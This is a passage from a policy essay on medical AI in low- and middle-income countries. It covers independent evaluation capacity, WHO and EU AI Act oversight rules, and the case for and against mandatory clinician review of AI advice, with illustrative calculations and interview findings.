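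Nobody was counting the messages to bereaved families in Mumbai, so no threshold would have flagged them. A council should therefore also be able to order a short suspension after a serious complaint of an unforeseen kind.

### Who can run the tests

A council that relies on the company's figures can judge only what the company chooses to measure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem across AI in general, using 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Its framework distinguishes four situations, based on who has authority over a test's design and who has authority over the resources it needs, including computing power, data, money and access to the model.

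| Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly others | Others | Extractive collaboration | Kenya's AI Safety Institute |
| The evaluator | Others, or nobody | Dependent innovation | AfroBench |
| The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Constrained independence | Lelapa AI |
| Others | The evaluator | Execution without design | EU AI Office |

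In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation, translated and annotated material in Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running any of the models. Credit for a test doesn't enable anyone to repeat it when the next model comes out, so the concern behind calling this work "extractive" is sound. The word itself may be harsh, because the researchers earned authorship and probably built skills, and Kenya's role had grown from annotation in earlier tests.

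Across the 12 projects, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the resources were at most partly independent. A company that lends computing credits can withdraw them, and researchers who know this may avoid embarrassing it. Adan and colleagues cite a "paradox of participation", in which people from poorer countries join the discussion but have no say over budgets or priorities. This is close to Sloane's charge, but applied to institutions instead of individuals.

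Most of these projects weren't about health, but one critiqued a medical benchmark, a standard set of test questions. It is one of the few cases where African researchers had full authority over the framework for judging AI, and they didn't need to run a model. A council with little money could start the same way, by checking whether a test's questions match the illnesses, drugs and languages in its own clinics.

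Communities need control over how developers use their languages in AI, as well as consultation. Nankya and colleagues note that Africa has more than 2,000 languages and that developers rarely train AI systems on text in them. A health chatbot is of little use to a patient if it can't speak her language, which is a strong reason to collect more text. But some communities may not want their language and traditions in an AI system at all, so Nankya and colleagues recommend asking permission first. They also advise researchers to budget for local technical skills and infrastructure, which would help a community check later how developers used its text.

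A Ugandan university could independently check how often the health workers and the AI in the country's malaria pilot were both wrong. It would need a random sample of the photographs, a trained panel to read them, and permission to publish whatever it found. It would also need enough money to repeat the check after every software update, from a funder that couldn't withdraw it over bad results. The check wouldn't take much computing power, because the AI's readings already exist.

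## Rules requiring human review, and the case against them

A university that checks malaria photographs finds errors after the fact. Official rules on medical AI also call for someone, usually a clinician, who can stop bad advice before it harms a patient. Critics object that in poor countries there may be no clinician to review the advice, and some researchers think clinicians review it badly even where there are plenty of them.

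### What WHO and the European Union ask for

The World Health Organization (WHO) published non-binding guidance on AI for health in 2021, and the ITU (2022), the UN's telecommunications agency, republished it. Under the guidance, people should stay in "full control" of health systems and medical decisions, and a clinician should be able to override the AI. The amount of oversight may depend on how risky the system is.

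Patients have a role in human review, mostly when an AI system is being designed and evaluated. WHO recommends a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate the system at critical points in its development and use. The idea also appears in French bioethics law. Professionals, patients and designers should choose those points together, and people affected by the system should take an active part in designing and evaluating it. When the system advises on a particular case, the patient's role is to give or refuse consent, and she shouldn't lose essential services if she refuses.

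BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* lists later WHO guidance on large multimodal models, which can work with images, sound and other data as well as text. The later guidance also proposes "human oversight colleges", in which health professionals and patients would help ensure that hospitals and clinics use new models properly. A college's power to stop a model would presumably depend on the government that set it up.

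Unlike the WHO guidance, the EU's AI Act is law. Its Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical ones. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for health care facilities, explains that a facility must designate qualified staff to supervise each system. They must be able to recognise unreliable output and have the authority and technical means to adapt the system or turn it off. Patients have no part in this oversight. Article 14 doesn't generally require staff to approve each recommendation, so what Baum and Laux call a switch would often be enough.

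The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Where the expert is missing

A rule that requires a qualified person to supervise the AI can work only where such a person is available. Some legal scholars argue that it is therefore the wrong rule where AI is used because there are no experts.

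The case against requiring human review starts with the reviewer's job, which is to correct errors, take account of the patient's values, explain the advice and answer for the result. For medical advice, this takes medical expertise. But health programmes in rural Nigeria have used an app to detect birth asphyxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen in newborns, because no medical expert was available. Programmes in remote parts of India use software to look for malaria because there are too few microscopists. If the law requires an expert reviewer, these programmes can comply only by switching the software off.

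The scholars think a strict review rule could violate the right to health, which covers both the quality of care and access to it. A state can't satisfy the right by choosing one over the other. The rule protects quality by removing the service from the people who had the least care to begin with.

The scholars instead propose rules based on another human right, the right to benefit from scientific progress. States would have to remove laws that unjustifiably keep people from useful technology, certify and regulate medical AI before anyone used it, and provide a legal remedy for people it harmed. The state, rather than a clinician at the bedside, would then oversee the AI. The scholars prefer China's approach, which promotes AI in rural areas that lack doctors, to the EU's, which starts by controlling risk.

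An invented example shows how much may depend on whether human review is required. Suppose 100 people need care and the only clinician can see 25 of them. The chance of a bad outcome is 20% without care, 8% with AI advice alone and 5% with AI advice that a clinician has reviewed.

| Arrangement | Expected bad outcomes per 100 people |
|---|---|
| No AI advice without review (25 reviewed, 75 without care) | 16.25 |
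| Review where possible (25 reviewed, 75 with AI alone) | 7.25 |
| AI alone for everyone | 8 |
| A second clinician (50 reviewed, 50 with AI alone) | 6.5 |

On these figures, the strict rule more than doubles the harm. It would reduce harm only if AI advice alone were worse than no care at all.

One objection to waiving human review is that poor patients would carry a risk that rich patients are spared. For example, a city patient might have a 5% chance of a bad outcome and a villager 8%, because the villager's government allowed her to be treated without a clinician. This is unfair, but requiring review would raise her risk to 20%, which is hardly fairer. WHO accepts that the balance of risk and benefit may differ in a country without enough health workers.

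The reply still has some force. The difference between the second and third rows is small, so a health ministry short of money may be tempted not to replace the clinician when she retires, and may never hire a second one. A measure meant to relieve the shortage could then make it permanent. A certificate with an expiry date, tied to a plan for training staff, would make this less likely.

The 8% figure also needs evidence behind it. A tool can do well in national tests and badly in a particular place, as Penda's tool did when it treated an oxygen level that is normal for Nairobi as abnormal. A regulator would need to test the tool where people will use it and compare it with the care patients there get now. The regulator should also check what happens after the tool gives its advice. WHO warns against large numbers of people receiving an accurate diagnosis but being unable to get treatment.

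The proposal's most serious gap is that it moves oversight from clinicians to the state without giving the target population a role in it. Villagers who would bear the extra risk have a strong claim to say whether it is worth taking, and on what conditions.

Some people accept medical AI that works without human oversight. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant worried about a system making decisions unsupervised, then added, "but that is the point of having the system, not so?" Others wanted a person always in the loop for health care, or the ability to opt out at any time.

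*Balancing Innovation and Control* suggests a compromise in which the amount of review depends on the possible harm. This works for a reminder to take iron tablets, which hardly needs a doctor's approval. It works less well for the most dangerous cases, because waiting is often dangerous too. If a woman bleeds heavily after giving birth at night, wrong advice could kill her, but so could making the midwife wait for a doctor. The amount of review should therefore depend on the harm from delay as well as the harm from an error.

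### Regulators who are just starting to run

State certification depends on regulators having the capacity to carry it out. For *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Baka, Krischer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 researchers and innovators working on health AI in 13 countries, including Kenya, Uganda, Ghana, Tanzania and Bangladesh. A participant from Kenya said, "Innovators are at kilometer ten, and the regulators are just starting to run." Another said that Mexico has no AI law, so companies either get approval abroad to gain credibility or simply launch their products, because no authority can stop them.

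Some agencies had tried to apply rules for hardware to software. One participant wanted to train regulators but found that many of them didn't know who was responsible for AI, and it took six or seven months to get a single agency to talk. The offer was useful, but it is a problem if regulators learn what to look for from the people whose products they will judge. Some interviewees said that ethics committees, by contrast, were too cautious about projects they didn't understand.

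These gaps weaken the case for replacing clinicians' review with certification, at least for now. Smaller countries might share a regulator, or accept another country's technical tests and do only the local testing themselves. A government can also set conditions, such as an outside audit, when it buys a system, without waiting for a new law.

The interviewees wanted to keep people in the loop. One said that a product should be "only AI-powered" and "never 100% AI", and another described a team that reviewed the AI's answers every day and reworked the poor ones. Their reasons were practical. Models trained on data from rich countries could be wrong about local patients, and one participant described a model that was 99% accurate but not much use. But several admitted that they lacked training in ethics, and one had made up personal principles because the country had no legislation to follow.

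Developers' support for human review deserves some weight, because daily checking costs them money. But they may also favour it because a clinician who approves the advice can share the blame when it goes wrong. The sample has other limits. Baka and colleagues recruited people with grants from one Canadian funder, for a project on sexual, maternal and reproductive health, and spoke to no more than three in any country. They didn't interview patients or community members as such.

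Many interviewees also called for communities to help design AI. One explained that in some places a project has to win over the chiefs and opinion leaders before it can approach anyone else. This is a sensible way to gain acceptance, but in a reproductive health project it may let an older man decide whether young women hear about contraception. The project would still need the women's own agreement.

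### The nearest person gets the blame

In rich countries, the debate in 2026 has been about whether review by clinicians works at all. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an analysis in *The BMJ*, argues that this review moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, a doctor sees a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she must document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer.

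The calculation used earlier for the Apache suicide-risk flag shows how fear of being sued could distort a doctor's judgement. Suppose a missed cancer is nine times as bad for the patient as a needless biopsy. The biopsy is then worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. But if that fear weighs on the doctor as heavily as the missed cancer, she will order the biopsy whenever the chance is above 1/(1 + 18), or about 5%. Patients with a risk between 5% and 10% will get a biopsy that does them more harm than good on average, even though the record will show that a human reviewed the advice.

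American rules also depend heavily on the individual clinician. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Nicholson Price's work on this reliance. The US Food and Drug Administration emphasises in its guidance that software should give clinicians the information to review the basis of each recommendation and apply their own judgement. Hospitals can test systems themselves, but this takes expertise and staff. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), Price observes that much of the governance is therefore left to whoever is in the room with the patient.

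Hughes, Iacovides and colleagues, who examine liability for medical AI, point to the known risk that blame for a failure in a partly automated system falls on the nearest human operator. In a low-resource clinic, that would be a clinical officer or community health worker, who had no say in choosing the software and is badly placed to defend herself. A company might respond to complaints by adding an instruction to verify all advice, which would cost the company nothing and wouldn't make her any better at verifying it.

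WHO suggests a fairer way to divide responsibility, in which everyone who develops or deploys a system is jointly responsible for the harm it causes, and injured people receive compensation without having to prove who was at fault. A no-fault compensation fund would help a villager much more than a right to sue a foreign company, and it would make health workers less afraid to reject bad advice. Companies whose products cause more harm would have to pay more into the fund, or they would have little reason to improve those products.

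### Review that reassures without protecting

Abulibdeh and colleagues make a harsher criticism in *Who's really in the loop?*, published in *The Lancet* and summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026). They call human review more a symbolic reassurance than a protection. In their view, AI can spread existing inequities on a huge scale, a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people disadvantaged in several ways at once, and clinicians work under pressures that prevent them from questioning the output properly.

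A single reviewer misses such harms partly because she sees too few cases, and a better reviewer would have the same trouble. Suppose that a clinician sees 5,000 patients a year and that 1% of them are women who speak a minority language and can't read. If the AI's advice harms 8% of these women and 4% of everyone else, she will see about four cases of harm among the 50 women instead of two, which is too small a difference for anyone to detect a pattern. A district that combined the records of 40 clinics would see about 160 cases instead of 80 and would almost certainly notice the difference, as long as someone had recorded the women's language and recognised the harms.

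The Lancet viewpoint is especially critical of review in poorer countries. It argues that where clinicians have very large patient loads, review that depends on people being continuously available is "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing". Review can increase risk if a developer tests less thoroughly because a doctor will check the advice, and the doctor checks less carefully because the developer has tested it.

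Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, making institutions liable instead of individual clinicians, and setting up community-owned governance with the authority to suspend harmful systems. Community governance would resemble the councils that Irfan and Sirvent want, and would need the same budget, data and fallback plan. Treating AI as one voice among several is harder in a clinic with only one health worker.

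### When a reviewer makes good advice worse

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues in the American medical journal *JAMA*, argues that AI working alone will soon give better care than doctors, whether or not they use AI, in tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments. If so, human review would make care worse. Emanuel is a bioethicist who has shown concern for patients' rights, for instance by including partnership with communities in his principles for research in developing countries. Two of his co-authors, Neal and Vinod Khosla, have business interests in medical AI.

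Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the evidence against requiring human review. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that adding AI improved people's results when they were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results significantly worse than the AI's own.

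The mechanism is simple enough to work out. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, s the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of good ones that she rejects by mistake. If each rejection of wrong advice prevents one harm and each rejection of good advice causes one, review helps only if

es > (1 − e)f

The table shows the limit on f for a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors.

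| Share of AI advice that is wrong | Most good advice she can reject before review does net harm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |

In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel made the same point about an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Very few people could stay within the limit in the last row. Penda's clinicians rejected nearly a quarter of red alerts outright, and most of those alerts were sound.

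But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a piece of wrong advice does 50 times as much harm as losing a piece of good advice, the limit in the last row rises to about 3%. A reviewer could stay within that limit by stepping in only when a recommendation might kill someone. This is a reason to give reviewers fewer recommendations to check, which would also suit a clinic with few staff.

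The experimental results may also depend on who took part and how they worked. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI, but points out that many of those people had never used an advanced system. Training might improve their results. But doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it, and Emanuel and colleagues cite signs of this among specialists who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

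The more basic objection is that AI has matched or beaten doctors on many written cases but may not do as well with real patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most studies rely on simulated cases and don't establish that AI is safe or effective in actual care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji compares this with decades of work on the quality of health care, in which hospitals often improved something measurable without making patients healthier. Ranji cites the trial at Penda, where better notes didn't clearly lead to fewer treatment failures. But clinicians there often ignored the AI's advice, so the trial is weak evidence of what the AI could have done alone.

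Emanuel and colleagues cite one trial with real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This task suits AI unusually well because insulin doses follow clear rules and patients can measure the result at home. Many patients in poor countries have other conditions whose treatment follows equally clear rules, such as high blood pressure.

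The American Medical Association remains firmly opposed to care without doctors. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want to go to an emergency room and be treated by a language model. Few Americans would, but someone several hours from the nearest doctor might welcome treatment by one.

The JAMA argument may apply sooner in poor places than in rich ones, because it depends on the AI being better than the person who would review it, and a community health worker with a few weeks' training is easier to surpass than a specialist. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay cites, expects AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class". But if Emanuel and colleagues are right, villagers might get better diagnoses than rich patients whose doctors insist on reviewing everything. The villagers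 would still lack laboratories, surgeons and medicines, and the AI would depend on what the health worker could measure and enter.

Even then, health systems would have a reason to keep people who can work without AI. Emanuel says hospitals will need skilled doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks. Many rural clinics have power cuts every week, so they would need people with these skills more than a hospital in Philadelphia would.

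### Four conditions and one clinical officer

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen take a middle position in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, they argue that oversight is meaningful only if the clinician involved has knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. These conditions are sensible, and a rural clinic with one clinical officer would be a good place to test them.

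A health worker who reviews an AI's recommendations probably knows more than the developer about local diseases and which drugs are in stock. But she is unlikely to know where the model tends to fail, and she has no colleague to consult. The developer could give her a one-page, plain-language list of the model's known errors and update it whenever a clinic reports a new one. The list would help her see which recommendations to check most carefully, though it would not cover errors nobody has found yet.

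Time is the hardest condition for human review to meet. If a clinician sees 40 patients in an eight-hour day, each gets 12 minutes. Visits at Penda Health were about three minutes longer with the AI tool. If the same happened at her clinic, she could see only 32 patients, and eight people who had walked there would go home without care. Measures of how well she reviewed the AI would not count them. She could avoid turning them away by reading only the most serious alerts, but then nobody would review the rest of the AI's advice.

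The health worker has plenty of formal authority because nobody senior is there to contradict her, but in practice it may cover only the patient in front of her. She can ignore a recommendation for a drug the clinic never has, but she can't stop the software from repeating it for the next 40 patients. If the district ranks clinics by how often staff follow the AI, she will feel less able to overrule it even in a single case.

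A health worker's ability to intervene depends on what else she can offer. If the AI recommends treating a child at home and she thinks he should go to hospital, she can reject the advice, but he will probably stay at home anyway if there is no ambulance and the family can't pay for a taxi. She also can't intervene when she is ill or on leave, and the software may go on advising whoever is covering for her.

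Expecting her to meet all four conditions alone would be unreasonable. A district could pay one doctor to take calls from ten clinics and look for patterns in the advice that staff reject, and give that doctor the power to switch off a faulty feature in all ten. Van de Sande and colleagues want to build the conditions into a system from purchase to retirement, so a ministry could write most of this into the contract before the software arrives.

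Where the conditions aren't met, regulators shouldn't count the clinical officer as a safeguard. They should test whether the software is safe enough even if she accepts everything it recommends, because on a busy day she may.

### Facts, goals and acceptable risks

If AI became more accurate than any clinician at diagnosis and at predicting the effects of treatment, some reasons for human judgement would weaken, but others would barely change.

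The reasons for human review that weaken are those about errors of fact, such as whether a child has malaria or whether a dose is safe. If a clinician introduces more of these errors than she corrects, her duty to the patient is a reason not to overrule the AI on a hunch. She should still speak up when she has information the AI lacks, for example that the road to the hospital has flooded. But a patient or a driver could also provide that information, so this is a reason to give the AI better information rather than to require an expert to approve its advice.

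A more accurate AI could tell patients their risks more precisely, but not what goals they ought to have or how much risk they ought to accept. For example, an AI might correctly calculate that going to hospital would cut the risk of death from 2% to 1% for a pregnant woman with dangerously high blood pressure. Going would also cost her family a month's income and leave nobody to look after her two small children. Two women in this position might make opposite choices without either making a factual mistake.

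An AI might learn to predict a patient's choice, perhaps better than her husband or doctor could. That would be useful if she were unconscious. While she is awake, somebody still has to ask her, because she hasn't agreed to anything just because the AI correctly predicts that she would.

Doctors sometimes claim that these choices are part of their job. Southwick reports that a framework the American Medical Association helped to write in 2026 makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals". Many physicians are good at helping a patient think through her choice, but the preferences and goals are hers. If an AI that speaks her language explains the options more clearly than a rushed clinician, she may be better off talking to the AI.

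Accuracy across a whole population also depends on a goal that somebody has chosen. A perfect version of SAHELI would have kept more women listening, but would still have counted a bereaved husband's listening as a success. A perfect model of lead exposure in Chicago could predict how many poisoned children each allocation of test kits would find, but the city would still have to decide whether to find as many as possible or to make sure that every neighbourhood got some kits.

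What counts as an acceptable risk depends partly on how people feel about who makes the mistakes. Emanuel told Southwick that people tend to forgive "death by human" more than "death by machine". A country might reasonably accept somewhat more deaths to have a person answerable for each one. But the people whose lives are at risk should have a say, and villagers without a doctor may see it differently from Americans with insurance. When an AI causes harm, someone must also pay compensation and put things right, but this could be the company or the ministry rather than the clinician.

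The existing rules fit these reasons badly. Article 14 relies on qualified staff, whose main advantage, catching factual errors, is the one most likely to shrink as AI improves. It gives no role to patients, whose claim to decide about goals and risks doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. WHO's guidance does better because it involves patients in design and evaluation, where people choose the goals. A government that stopped requiring expert review of a well-tested tool could still make that part of the guidance binding. In a programme like ARMMAN's, it could require the charity to ask mothers what the calls should achieve before anyone trained the model, and again each year.
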